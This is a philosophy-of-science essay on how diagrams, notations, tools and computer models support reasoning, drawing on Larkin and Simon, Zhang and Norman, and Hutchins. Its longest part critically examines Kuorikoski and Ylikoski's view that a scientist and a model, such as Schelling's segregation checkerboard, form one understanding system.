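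Neural networks are good at matching and completing patterns, so if the mind is one, it is puzzling that people can carry out a long series of steps. David Rumelhart and his colleagues, who modelled the mind this way, proposed that people manage it by using external representations (Davies 2001, summarising a draft by the philosopher Ronald Giere). Working on paper turns one hard problem into a series of easy ones, such as seeing "3 × 7" and thinking "21".

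The choice of notation also affects how hard a problem is. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, point out that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same. But Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, modelled addition and multiplication step by step in both systems and found them computationally similar. People today probably struggle with Roman multiplication partly because nobody has taught them a good method for it.

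### When a diagram beats sentences

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways in which representations can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if a person could work out everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates can contain the same information as a graph, but a peak in the curve is obvious only on the graph.

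One of their examples is a problem about two weights and three pulleys. A rope runs over pulley A, with the first weight on one end and the second on the other. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which goes over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. How heavy must the second weight be to balance the first?

If the first weight is 1, the rope over pulley A pulls with a force of 1 on each side, so the rope that holds pulley A carries 2. That rope pulls up on each side of pulley C with a force of 2, for a total of 4. The first rope adds another 1, so the second weight is 5.

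The physics is simple, but the ropes are hard to keep track of. Larkin and Simon modelled a solver who works from a list of sentences and searches it for the facts each step requires. Over seven steps, this solver has to look at 138 items. The first step takes 25, because the solver must check the entire list to make sure no other rope holds the first weight. A solver with a diagram uses the same rules of physics but can see everything at one place, then move to a neighbouring one. This solver has almost no searching to do, and the few false starts fail immediately.

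In a second example, about geometry, the diagram mainly helps the solver to recognise things. Two lines cross each other between two parallel lines, and one cuts in half the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The solver must prove that the two triangles they form have the same size and shape. The wording does not list the triangles' corners, sides or angles, but anyone who draws the four lines can see the triangles. Working from the wording alone, Larkin and Simon's program started with 15 items, had to add 78 more to identify these parts, and then needed only 10 more for the proof.

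These figures describe modelled solvers, not people. Larkin and Simon assume that visual perception takes practically no effort, and the figure of 138 depends on how the modelled solver searches the list. A solver who indexed the ropes would have less to search. The exact size of the saving therefore means little, but it is hard to doubt that a diagram saves some work. Everyone they saw attempt the pulley problem drew a sketch.

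Diagrams also help with subjects that have no physical shape, such as economics. A demand curve shows the price buyers will pay for each quantity of a product, and a supply curve shows the price sellers require. The market settles where the two cross. Suppose buyers will pay 10 − Q for the last of Q units and sellers require 2 + Q. The curves cross at 4 units and a price of 6. An economist can make a what-if inference about a tax of 2 per unit on sellers by moving the supply curve up by 2. The curves then cross at 3 units and a price of 7, so the price rises by only half of the tax.

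A diagram helps only people who know how to use it. Physics teachers complain that their students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suggest that these students may lack the rules for inferring anything from the diagrams. Similarly, a chess expert sees an open file (an empty column leading towards the opponent) where a beginner sees only separate empty squares.

Mößner (2015), in *Visual Information and Scientific Understanding*, agrees that reading scientific images takes a trained eye, but argues that in some cases nobody could reach understanding without them. Some philosophers doubt that images can be so important. John Norton, for instance, holds that we can put everything in a thought experiment into words without loss, so the reasoning doesn't depend on the mental picture. This argument is weaker than it looks, because even if the translation loses no information, a reader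 of the words may be unable to draw the same conclusions in any reasonable time. Some images are therefore indispensable to people, given the limits of human memory and eyesight, though perhaps not to every possible reasoner.

We can't conclude that pictures are generally better than text. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers quote a 1992 complaint that nobody clearly understood the processes that make pictures beneficial, and they extend it to all graphical representations. They suspect this is partly because these representations vary so much.

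### Rules that nobody has to remember

Paper does not stop anyone from starting a row of a multiplication in the wrong column, but some objects do prevent mistakes. Zhang and Norman studied this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three objects of different sizes between three places until they reach a target arrangement. Their version has three rules:

1. Move only one object at a time.
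2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move an object only if it is the largest in its place.

Eighteen students at the University of California, San Diego, each solved three versions of the puzzle in random order. One version used oranges on plates, and the students had to memorise all three rules. Another used rings on poles, with the largest ring always on top. Nobody could take a smaller ring first, so the experimenters did not need to mention the third rule. The last version used stacked cups full of coffee. The students could not move a cup with another on top of it, and putting a smaller cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so they had to remember only the first rule.

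Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment. The shortest solution takes seven moves.

| Version | Rules to remember | Time (seconds) | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

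Every error broke a rule that the student had memorised. The difference between the rings and the cups was not statistically significant, so the experiment mainly shows that the cups were easier than the oranges. Two further experiments, with 24 students each, had similar results. Students who had memorised all three rules took 21.5 seconds for each move that the shortest solution requires, while those with the coffee cups took 9.0.

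The cups may have helped in ways besides saving memory. Students moved the smallest object to its final place first, a good strategy, in 16 of 18 games with cups but only 11 of 18 with oranges. The coffee rule is also only partly in the cups, since it relies on students knowing that a waiter should not spill coffee in front of a customer.

In another experiment, 36 students solved versions of the problem in which position, size or colour carried the information that the rules depend on. They were faster and made fewer errors when position carried it. This evidence from human subjects fits Larkin and Simon's view that diagrams help largely because they organise information by location.

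Zhang and Norman conclude that external representations are an indispensable part of such tasks, not just aids to memory. Norman adds that the task becomes easier if we count the student and the cups together as doing it, but if we count only the student, it becomes a different task, with one rule to think about instead of three.

The students had perfectly obeyed the rules that the cups enforced, but few could state those rules after the games. A student who had learned the puzzle only with cups might therefore do badly with oranges, although the experiment did not test this. If understanding is an ability, it matters a great deal whether we test it with the cups or without them.

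### A ship's crew and two laboratories

Scientific and technical work often involves many people and instruments. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes his study of how the crew of a US Navy ship keeps track of its position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off each landmark's direction. They report the directions by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log. A plotter then draws a line on the chart from each landmark. The ship must be somewhere on every line, so it is where the lines cross. In practice, three lines usually form a small triangle, and if the triangle is large, the plotter can tell that something has gone wrong.

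Hutchins treats the whole procedure as a computation in which each stage turns one representation into another. An angle on an instrument becomes spoken numbers, then writing, then a line on the chart. The crew also has shortcuts that replace calculation with something easier. A ship moving at one knot covers about 100 yards in three minutes, so if the ship has moved 1,500 yards between positions plotted three minutes apart, the plotter can drop two zeros to get a speed of 15 knots.

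This approach, distributed cognition, differs from the extended mind thesis. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018) explain in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* that it identifies cognition with the production, transmission and transformation of representations across people and objects. A line on a chart can be one of these representations without being anyone's mental state. The system also doesn't need to be centred on one person's mind, whereas the system of Otto and his notebook is centred on Otto's.

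The approach explains well how the ship gets a reliable position, but this does not imply that anyone aboard understands the whole process. A sailor can report a direction correctly without knowing where the ship is, and a plotter can use a chart without knowing how its makers projected the globe onto a flat surface. Giere has stressed that the explanation also does not imply that the crew and its instruments together know the position.

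Nancy Nersessian, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and her colleagues studied biomedical engineering laboratories in a similar way. Researchers in one laboratory used a "flow loop", a device that pushes liquid over cells from the lining of blood vessels to imitate the forces of flowing blood. They could change the flow and see how the cells responded, which would be hard to do inside a living body. Researchers in another laboratory grew networks of rat neurons on a dish of electrodes and were puzzled by bursts of activity that spread across them. One researcher built a computer simulation of such a network. The group found patterns in the bursts by displaying the simulated activity on a screen, and used what they learned to help control the living network.

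Nersessian argues that the researchers' mental models and the devices they build form a single reasoning system, and that each changes as the other does. Her studies show that building a model can be part of working out what to think, rather than a way to record thoughts already formed. But they do not settle where the thinking happens, since a defender of embedded cognition could accept every detail.

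### Formats and tools in science

Marion Vorms argues that different formats for a theory make different inferences easy, even when the formats are formally and empirically equivalent. Her examples are classical mechanics and Feynman diagrams, which are drawings that physicists use to calculate how particles interact. She rejects the view, common among philosophers of science, that a theory is something abstract that stays the same however scientists write it down. Knuuttila (2011), in *Modelling and representing*, cites her argument to support a similar view about models.

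A pendulum is a simple illustration. In Newton's format, a physicist lists the forces on the weight, which are gravity and the pull of the string. Only gravity acts along the arc of the swing, so

θ″ = −(g/l) sin θ

where θ is the string's angle from the vertical, θ″ is the rate at which the angle's speed changes, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the string. In Lagrange's format, the physicist writes down the kinetic energy minus the potential energy and applies a standard procedure. The result is the same equation, but the pull of the string never appears.

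Newton's and Lagrange's formats both show that making a pendulum's string four times as long would double the time of a small swing. Newton's format is better for working out whether a faster swing would break the string, because its list of forces already includes the string's pull. A physicist can also find this force in Lagrange's format, but only by adding another variable. When one pendulum hangs from another, Lagrange's format is usually more convenient, because the physicist doesn't have to deal with the forces in the strings.

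Two physicists who know equivalent versions of mechanics may differ in which questions they can answer, or can answer before they run out of time and patience. If understanding is the ability to make what-if inferences, as some hold, then the choice of version may affect understanding and not just convenience, even if the content of the theory is the same.

Knuuttila applies the same thought to models and suggests that we see them as "epistemic tools", concrete objects designed to make certain questions manageable, which scientists learn from by building and manipulating them. Most philosophers say that a model gives us knowledge because it represents some part of the world, but this makes it puzzling that models teach us so much when they are full of simplifications and falsehoods. On Knuuttila's view, a simplification need not be a defect, because it may be what makes the model usable as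 a tool.

A tool's physical form matters because nobody can manipulate a purely abstract structure. Knuuttila borrows an example from Ursula Klein, who calls the chemical formulas introduced by Jacob Berzelius "paper tools". Chemists could rearrange the letters and numbers to try out ideas about how substances are made up, as long as the total for each element stayed the same. In modern notation, a chemist can rewrite alcohol, C₂H₆O, as C₂H₄ + H₂O. This suggests that alcohol might break down into ethylene and water, which it does in hot sulphuric acid.

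But the chemist could also write C₂H₆O as CO + CH₄ + H₂, and nothing on paper shows which rearrangements happen in a flask. Someone could become skilled at manipulating a model that is badly wrong about the world. Knuuttila answers that scientists build existing theory and data into a model from the start, then compare its results with observations and with other models. This sensibly explains why scientists trust their models, but it seems to bring back part of the idea that Knuuttila wanted to do without, since the comparisons are useful mainly because they show whether the model is right about something. Knuuttila accepts that many models represent the world successfully, and objects only to treating accuracy as the whole explanation of how we learn from them.

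### Working a representation and using a device that infers

With representations such as the pulley drawing and the coffee cups, the user draws the inferences. In Larkin and Simon's model, the facts of the problem are on paper, but the rules of physics are in the solver's memory, and the solver has to apply them to calculate the load. The coffee cups do slightly more, because they block some wrong moves, but the player still has to choose every move.

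A calculator performs the inference itself. Someone who types in 567 × 843 gets 477,981 without recalling the times tables. The button that rotates a shape in Tetris is a very simple device of this kind. The user of a calculator still has to decide that multiplication is the right operation, enter the numbers correctly and know what quantity the answer represents. A careful user will also notice that 600 × 800 is 480,000, so 477,981 is plausible and 47,798 is not.

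Computer models can take over much more of the reasoning than diagrams or notations can. The user still picks a question, sets the starting values, interprets the output and judges whether the model suits the case. Some users wrote the equations themselves and could, with enough time, follow any step by hand, while others have never seen the equations.

Some cases fall in between, such as the slide rule. Its makers spaced the marks so that adding two lengths multiplies the numbers beside them. The user can move the slide and read the scale without knowing about the spacing, but has to place the decimal point, and so needs a rough idea of the answer in advance.

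Which part of the inference the user hands over matters for understanding. When Ines works out on an envelope how a more distant moon would affect the tides, she supplies the cube law, the arithmetic and the comparison with the sun. If she uses a calculator, she hands over only the arithmetic. If she types the new distance into a computer model of the tides and reads off the height of the water, the program supplies the law as well. Her answer may be better, because a good model can account for coastlines and the depth of the sea. But Joel could get the same answer by typing in the same distance, since the program doesn't require its user to know the law.

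## Kuorikoski and Ylikoski on the scientist and the model as one reasoner

In their 2015 paper, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, philosophers then both at the University of Helsinki, argue that a scientist who reasons with a model forms a single system with it, and that this system is what understands. Their argument makes it harder to say, as most people would, that Ines understands the tides and that Joel, who only types a distance into a program, does not.

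Kuorikoski and Ylikoski wanted to solve two puzzles about scientific models. The first is how scientists can learn something new about the world by manipulating a model, which is an artificial stand-in for part of it. The second is how models that contain falsehoods can explain anything if explanations have to be true. Their solution combines a theory of explanation, an account of understanding as an ability, a theory of representation and the idea that modelling is extended cognition.

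### Explaining why one thing happened rather than another

On their view, an explanation always answers a contrastive question, one that asks why something is one way rather than another. It picks out what makes the difference between the fact and the alternative. Someone who asks why the tides in the Bay of Fundy are so high might want to know why they are higher than those in mid-ocean, which is mostly because of the shape of the bay, or why today's tides are higher than last week's, which is because of the positions of the sun and moon.

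Kuorikoski and Ylikoski view understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences. They get to this view from explanation, because anyone who knows what made the difference to an outcome can also say what would have happened without it. The more such inferences a person can make, and the more precise they are, the more the person understands, although inferences about important matters count for more.

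However, some correct what-if inferences explain nothing. A physicist who knows that making a pendulum's string four times as long doubles the time of its swing can also infer that if the swing took twice as long, the string would be four times as long. But the time of the swing does not explain the length of the string. The philosopher James Woodward, whose theory of causal explanation Kuorikoski and Ylikoski build on, deals with this by asking what would happen if someone intervened. Lengthening the string would slow the swing, but the string would stay the same length if someone slowed the swing by hand.

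Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can use Woodward's answer for causal explanations. But they also allow explanations that cite other kinds of dependence, such as the dependence of a whole on its parts, and it is less clear what counts as an intervention in those cases. They therefore need a fuller account of which what-if inferences are explanatory.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski deny that understanding is a special mental state. They point out that we judge whether someone understands something by whether the person can draw the right conclusions, not by trying to look into the person's mind. Having a good mental model may be necessary, but we judge whether the model is good by how well its owner reasons. This is true, but it may show only that performance is our best evidence of understanding. Doctors recognise measles by the rash, but the rash is not the disease. A better argument for their view is that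 it separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, since mental-state accounts can easily confuse the two.

### Schelling's checkerboard

Their main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Many cities have neighbourhoods where nearly everybody belongs to the same ethnic group. An obvious explanation is that people want to live among their own group, but Schelling asked whether segregation could arise even if nobody wanted it.

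The model is a checkerboard on which each square is a home. Some squares are empty, and agents of two kinds, A and B, occupy the rest. An agent's neighbours are the agents on the surrounding squares. Any agent who is dissatisfied with the mix of neighbours moves to an empty square, and this continues until everyone is satisfied.

If every agent wants to be in the majority, it is easy to see without a model that the board will segregate. Surprisingly, it also segregates when agents only want to avoid being in a small minority, for example less than a third of their neighbourhood. Each of these agents would be happy to live in a mixed area, even one where the other group outnumbers their own by nearly two to one.

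For example, suppose an A has eight neighbours, three of whom are A's. That is 37.5%, so this agent stays. If one of the three moves out, the agent has two A's among seven neighbours, or 28.6%, and moves too. Its new square may be next to a B who had two B's among six neighbours, which is exactly a third. This B now has two among seven, and leaves. Each move can trigger others in both the old neighbourhood and the new one. Agents surrounded by their own kind stay, so clusters tend to last once they form.

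In Uri Wilensky's version of the model for NetLogo, a program that many teachers use, agents start in random places, and on average about 50% of their neighbours are like them. When agents want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them, the average rises to about 70%. This is more than twice the share that any of them required, though the board does not segregate completely.

Other researchers have since varied Schelling's assumptions in many ways. Their results, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski report them, answer several questions that are very hard to answer by thought alone:

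| What if... | Without a model | With the checkerboard models |
|---|---|---|
| people only wanted to avoid being less than a third of their neighbourhood? | The groups would probably stay mixed | The groups separate |
| people paid attention to a larger or smaller area? | Hard to say | The groups still separate in most cases |
| more or fewer homes were empty? | Hard to say | The groups still separate in most cases |
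| people were more likely to make random errors when they moved? | Hard to say | The groups may stay mixed |
| people's preferences took a different mathematical form? | Hard to say | The groups may stay mixed |

The first entry under "Without a model" is a guess at what most people would say. The others are hard to work out because each agent's choice depends on what other agents choose, and nobody can keep track of hundreds of these choices in working memory.

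### The argument for a single reasoner

Someone who moves coins around a board, or runs a program that does the same, makes inferences that they couldn't make alone. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the system doing the thinking is "the model-modeler pair". Their argument comes to this:

1. Understanding a phenomenon is being able to make correct what-if inferences about it.
2. For phenomena like segregation, the scientist cannot make many of these inferences without a model.
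3. The scientist and the model together can make them.
4. So the scientist and the model together are what understands.

They expect readers to find this conclusion unintuitive. They reply that only the feeling of understanding has to be in the scientist's mind, and that science aims to increase our collective ability to make correct what-if inferences, not to give scientists satisfying experiences. For that aim, they argue, it matters little how much of the inference happens in a brain.

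This is a good reason to value models, but it doesn't establish that the scientist and the model are one reasoner. When a person needs a ladder to reach the roof, we say that the person can reach it with a ladder, and see no need to say that the person and the ladder reach it together. Similarly, a defender of embedded cognition can accept that understanding is an ability and say that the scientist has this ability when a model is available. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski don't discuss this alternative. They call the use of outside aids for inference a paradigm case of extended cognition and cite Clark's work.

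Their best reply would be that a simulation carries out inferences, whereas a ladder does not climb. If a scientist worked out every agent's move in her head, we would call it reasoning. By the parity principle, it should also count as reasoning when a computer does it. This reply has the same problems as the parity principle, but it explains why a simulation might be a better candidate than a ladder. It also suggests that a simulation is a better candidate than a real checkerboard, on which the scientist has to work out each move herself. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, however, treat simulations and checkerboards alike. In their view, it makes no difference whether the model is in the scientist's head, on a table, on paper or in a computer.

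Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, states more explicitly what such a claim relies on. He argues that computer simulations are arguments, and that a scientist who runs a simulation is going through the argument. But he says the second claim depends on the extended mind hypothesis. Someone who rejects that hypothesis could still agree that we can reconstruct every simulation as an argument, and that this is how simulations give us knowledge.

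Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also set no conditions like those Clark and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook. A model that a sociologist borrows for an afternoon would be part of what understands segregation until she returns it. This is less absurd than the same claim about belief would be, because abilities often depend on equipment. A violinist needs a violin to play, but we still say she can play while it is being repaired. We might likewise say that the sociologist still understands segregation after she returns the model.

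Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the model is part of the subject that understands, which is a stronger claim than that a model can be a vehicle of understanding. They also say that scientific understanding proper consists in the abilities of the scientific community, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each scientist and model form a subject of their own.

### What models add, and how to measure it

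Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that models can improve understanding by making scientists state their assumptions, by making inferences more reliable, and by allowing scientists to make inferences they could not make before.

A verbal claim such as "people prefer their own kind" can leave a lot vague, but anyone who programs the checkerboard has to decide how strong the preference is, how far each agent can see and where dissatisfied agents go. Other assumptions stay outside the model. The checkerboard has no housing agencies, so anyone who applies it to a real city has to assume something about what the agencies do there, and may not notice doing so.

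As for reliability, a computer almost always executes its instructions correctly. But the instructions may contain bugs, programmers have their own habits, and simulations written in different languages are difficult to compare. The table above illustrates the third benefit, making new inferences possible.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski propose measuring how much understanding a model adds by comparing the correct what-if inferences that scientists can make with it and without it. They suggest checking for illusions of understanding in a similar way, by finding out whether the model gives scientists more or fewer false beliefs about their own ability to make inferences. They describe the comparison as easy in principle but do not carry it out.

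"Without it" could mean before the scientist learns about the model, or after she has learned from it but no longer has it in front of her. Suppose a sociologist tries to answer 20 what-if questions about segregation. She answers 5 correctly before she learns about the checkerboard model and 15 with it on her screen. A year later, without the model, she answers 9, because she has learned how one move can lead to another. She gave ten more correct answers with the model than she did at first, but she can now give four of those by herself. The model was an aid for those four, so only the other six could show that her understanding is partly in the model.

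Even those six do not show this, because the comparison measures only how much the sociologist depends on a thing. If she can't read the questions without her glasses, the glasses will get a very high score. The comparison is most useful for deciding whether a tool is worth having.

The test also needs an independent source of correct answers. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Andrés Páez, a philosopher who applies the ability view to machine learning, doubts that an account of understanding that relies on what-if inferences can also require them to be true. Many statements about what would have happened are impossible to check, and scientists can accept them only as consequences of a theory or causal model that is itself uncertain. Such statements can still be true, but being unable to check them is a serious problem for the test. Nobody can rerun the history of Chicago with more tolerant residents,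 so nobody can score the sociologist's answers with much confidence. Answers about pulleys or pendulums are much easier to score.

Páez also quotes a later version of the account, published in 2023, in which Kuorikoski equates understanding with being able to place a phenomenon correctly among the different ways things could be. Kuorikoski adds that the criteria for what is understandable have changed over time. One example is the change from thinking of a species as having a fixed essence to Darwin's view of it as a varying population. New fields such as machine learning often have their own conception of understanding.

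This seems to conflict with the 2015 paper, where the only standard is whether inferences are correct. The two views are consistent if history changes which possibilities scientists consider and which questions they think are worth asking, while the world still determines the right answers. If so, two scientists with the same abilities could differ in how much they understand by the standards of their own fields.

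### Understanding a model and understanding with it

A person can be very good at using a model and still know little about the world. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski therefore distinguish understanding a model from understanding with a model, which means using it to understand something else. Understanding a model means knowing how its results change when its assumptions change. It includes being able to adapt the model to new situations, anticipate which ingredients will fit together, and judge which parts matter most when applying it to real cases.

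Scientists often get this kind of understanding by proving theorems about a model or by trying different settings. They learn nothing directly about the world this way, but they get better at using the model. Stories can also help. For example, economists teach the prisoner's dilemma with a story about two suspects who each have to decide whether to confess. The danger is that a whole field may come to study its models for their own sake, as critics often accuse theoretical microeconomics of doing.

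Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that understanding a model is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a phenomenon with it. The sociologist may know exactly what the checkerboard will do at every threshold and still be wrong about Chicago, because she also needs to know about the city itself, and she can easily mistake her skill with the model for that understanding.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski are particularly worried about ready-made simulations. Scientists increasingly use software libraries or modify programs that other people wrote, and may not know all the assumptions in them. Such users can get results but can't say what would happen if part of the simulation were different, or where it stops applying. Someone who programs a simulation from scratch has to think about these things.

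Joel's situation with the tide program is similar. He can get correct answers about a more distant moon, but if he asks about a moon so close that it would break apart, he may not realise that the program was never meant for that case. On Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, what Joel and the program understand together is shallow and unreliable as long as Joel doesn't understand the program.

That verdict seems right, but their theory does not explain it very well. If the pair is what understands, and the pair gives correct answers, it is not obvious why it should matter how much of the knowledge is Joel's. One explanation is that judging where a model applies is a kind of what-if inference, and at present the person usually has to do it. A program that warned Joel when his question was outside its range would then do some of this inference for him, so the pair would understand more even though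 Joel had learned nothing.

### True explanations from false models

The checkerboard leaves out most of the well-known causes of segregation, such as differences in wealth, discrimination by lenders, and estate agents steering families towards particular areas. Some critics have said it "trivializes and endorses racism". Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think this criticism is unfair, partly because the critics judge Schelling's original model by findings from forty years of later work. But the model is plainly false as a description of any city.

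They answer that an explanation can be true even if the model behind it is not true as a whole, as long as the dependence that the explanation cites matches a real one closely enough. Some falsehoods isolate a single cause. Galileo ignored air resistance to study falling bodies, and the checkerboard model leaves out wealth to isolate the effect of people's preferences about neighbours. Other falsehoods, such as placing homes on a square grid, only make a model easier to work with.

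Falsehoods of the second kind are harmless only if the result does not depend on them. Scientists test this by replacing one false but convenient assumption with another and checking whether the result still holds. This is called robustness analysis. If segregation appeared only on square grids, it would be an artefact of the grid. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that we should judge a whole family of models together, since any single model might produce its result for the wrong reasons.

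In the checkerboard family of models, segregation survives most changes to the size of the neighbourhood, the agents' preferences and the number of vacant homes. How fast it develops and what pattern it takes are much less robust. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski rightly say that the exceptions are informative too, since someone who knows when a result fails can answer more what-if questions.

But if every model in the family lets agents move wherever there is a vacancy, the models' agreement is no evidence about a city where many families can't afford to move. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept that robustness is not enough to show that a result holds in the real world. They describe using such a model to explain a real case as a bet that its mechanism plays a central part. If the bet is wrong, the model shows at most how segregation could have happened.

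A harder problem is that a model could be completely wrong and still give correct answers by accident. It would then seem to provide understanding, since understanding is the ability to give correct answers. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski reply that a model represents something to the extent that someone can use it to make correct inferences about that thing. A model that reliably supports correct what-if inferences therefore represents the dependencies involved, so it can't be completely wrong. They admit in a footnote that it is logically possible for a model built on unsound principles to succeed by pure accident, but say they know of no such case.

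Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom is perhaps the nearest thing to one. In this 1913 model, the electron circles the nucleus in one of several fixed orbits, and the atom gives off light when the electron drops to a lower orbit. No such orbits exist, but a physicist can use the model to work out what would happen if the nucleus had twice the charge. Each drop would release four times as much energy, which is what happens in a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons.

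The philosopher Alisa Bokulich argues that Bohr's model explains the light from hydrogen even though its electron orbits are fictions. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could say that the model correctly represents how the light depends on the charge but misrepresents how the electron moves. Both descriptions fit the case. But if Bohr's model can provide a true explanation, the requirement that explanations be true is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to the pattern of dependence and not to what produces that pattern.

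### Five ways for one explanation to be better than another

Counting what-if inferences is a crude way to compare explanations. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski therefore use five dimensions of explanatory power, which they had set out in 2010. The checkerboard is strong on some of them and weak on others:

- Non-sensitivity is the degree to which the dependence would survive changes in background conditions. The checkerboard is strong here, since so many changes leave the result intact.
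- Precision is how fine a difference in the outcome the explanation can account for. The mathematics of the checkerboard is exact, but it cannot tell a sociologist why one city is slightly more segregated than another.
- Factual accuracy is how free the explanation is from falsehoods, and the checkerboard has many.
- Degree of integration is how well the explanation connects with other knowledge. The checkerboard belongs to a large family of models, so researchers can use each other's results.
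- Cognitive salience is how easily people can follow the explanation and reason with it. Anyone can try the checkerboard with two kinds of coin.

The first four mainly concern the number and quality of inferences a person can make, while salience concerns how easily and reliably the person can make them. Improving one dimension often makes another worse. A simulation of every household in Chicago might be much more accurate than the checkerboard, but it would be harder to use and might hide the few dependencies that matter. This is why Kuorikoski and Ylikoski do not expect hyper-realistic models to be the best route to understanding complex systems.

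Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, draws a simpler distinction between a factive dimension, how explanations relate to the world, and a pragmatic one, how they relate to us. Factual accuracy clearly belongs to the first and cognitive salience to the second. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski need both dimensions because their reasoner consists of a person and a model, and a clumsy connection between the two limits what the combined reasoner can do. On their view, a better user interface can increase scientific understanding without adding any facts. It can also do harm if it makes a simulation so easy to play with that users stop thinking about its assumptions.

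Salience also depends on training. A scientist may think one model explains more than another only because it is more familiar, and someone who knows the checkerboard model well may start to see Schelling's process behind every kind of segregation.

### Whether such models explain, and what makes them representations

Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott argued in 2013 that economic models do not explain anything. At most, they suggest explanations that researchers must establish in some other way. On this view, Schelling's model gave sociologists a hypothesis about Chicago, but the model is not part of the explanation even if the hypothesis is true.

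Kuorikoski and Ylikoski reply that a model is only one part of the practice of explaining, so there is no sharp line between suggesting an explanation and giving one. A model contributes to explanation if it makes explanatory inferences more reliable or makes new ones possible. They concede that many economic models may do neither, and may serve mainly to show off the modeller's mathematical ability.

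Kuorikoski and Ylikoski agree with Alexandrova and Northcott that someone who wants to explain segregation in Chicago needs evidence about Chicago, including what its residents prefer and how much discrimination they face. They disagree about whether the model still contributes to the explanation once that evidence is in. It is hard to see how Schelling's model could be left out, because surveys might establish that people in Chicago have mild preferences, but without the model nobody would see how these could produce a segregated city. Models that only restate in symbols what everyone could already infer are more vulnerable to Alexandrova and Northcott's criticism.

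Other philosophers complain that the theory of representation explains too little. Many had hoped to explain why we can learn about the world from a model by saying that the model represents the world, perhaps because the two are similar or share a structure. If representing the world just means supporting correct inferences about it, this explanation only restates what it was meant to explain.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept that their theory does not provide such an explanation, and they deny that a general one exists. They say it is no accident that tokens on a grid are a good way for creatures with eyes and hands to keep track of imaginary residents. But they think that what makes a tool suitable differs from case to case, and that finding out is a job for cognitive science. This is reasonable, but in particular cases a model will often work because something in it resembles something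 in the world. The checkerboard is informative about cities only if real people, like the agents, move away when too few of their neighbours are like them.

The theory also has trouble with bad models. In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg argue that what makes something a representation is a separate question from what makes it an accurate one. They imagine a shipbuilder who has no plans of a ship and uses an empty barrel as a model of it. The barrel is a terrible representation of the ship, but still a representation. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can say that it represents the ship to a small degree, because it supports a few correct inferences. But on their theory, a model that supported none would not represent anything, so it could not be a misrepresentation either.

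Nguyen and Frigg prefer an account in which the user needs a key for translating features of the model into claims about the world. The key for the checkerboard might match a square to a home but not match a round of moves to any particular length of time. This makes it clear which of the model's features the user takes to represent something in the world. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski are less explicit about this, saying only that an assumption doesn't represent anything if users draw no conclusions about the world from it.

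Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, instead try to explain representation entirely through inference. They think earlier inferential theories still relied on something else, such as denotation, the relation between a name and the thing it names. Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, argues in response that models cannot do without denotation. The question matters for Kuorikoski and Ylikoski because they speak of inferences "concerning the phenomenon", and something has to make an inference concern Chicago and not Detroit. But their claim that the scientist and the model reason together doesn't depend on whether the model refers to Chicago by denotation or in some other way.

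### A table with every answer

An imaginary table lists the correct answer to every what-if question about the tides, for a moon at any distance, a sun of any mass and an ocean of any depth. Joel can find any answer in a second. He and the table together can answer more questions than Ines, so on Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account they should understand the tides better than she does. But Joel only looks things up, and the table is only a list. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar example, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation, to argue that behaviour alone can't show intelligence.

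Kuorikoski and Ylikoski do not discuss this case. Their reply about accidental success comes closest, but it doesn't help them here, because it makes the table look more like a source of understanding. By their definition, the table represents the tides because it supports correct inferences.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could answer that looking something up is not inferring. When they describe the model and modeller as one system, they mention a set of formal rules that lead from assumptions to conclusions while preserving truth, and the table contains no such rules. This answer would exclude the table, but it would make understanding depend on how a system produces its answers and not only on whether they are correct. This fits poorly with their rejection of mental-state accounts, which they based partly on the fact that we judge understanding by performance. The answer would also be hard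 to apply to a program whose workings nobody knows, since its user could not tell whether it calculates its answers or retrieves them.

Alternatively, they could use their five dimensions. The table is accurate and precise, but it has little cognitive salience, because a list of separate answers does not show which factors matter. Joel could change this by looking up the tidal effect for moons at two and three times the present distance. He would find 1/8 and 1/27 of the present effect, and he might notice the cube law. But then he would have learned something he can use without the table, and the table would have been an aid.

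They could also accept that Joel and the table understand the tides. This would fit their view that science aims at correct inferences, not satisfying experiences. The claim is less strange than it sounds if a whole community uses the table to build harbours and predict floods, but it remains very strange when made about Joel.

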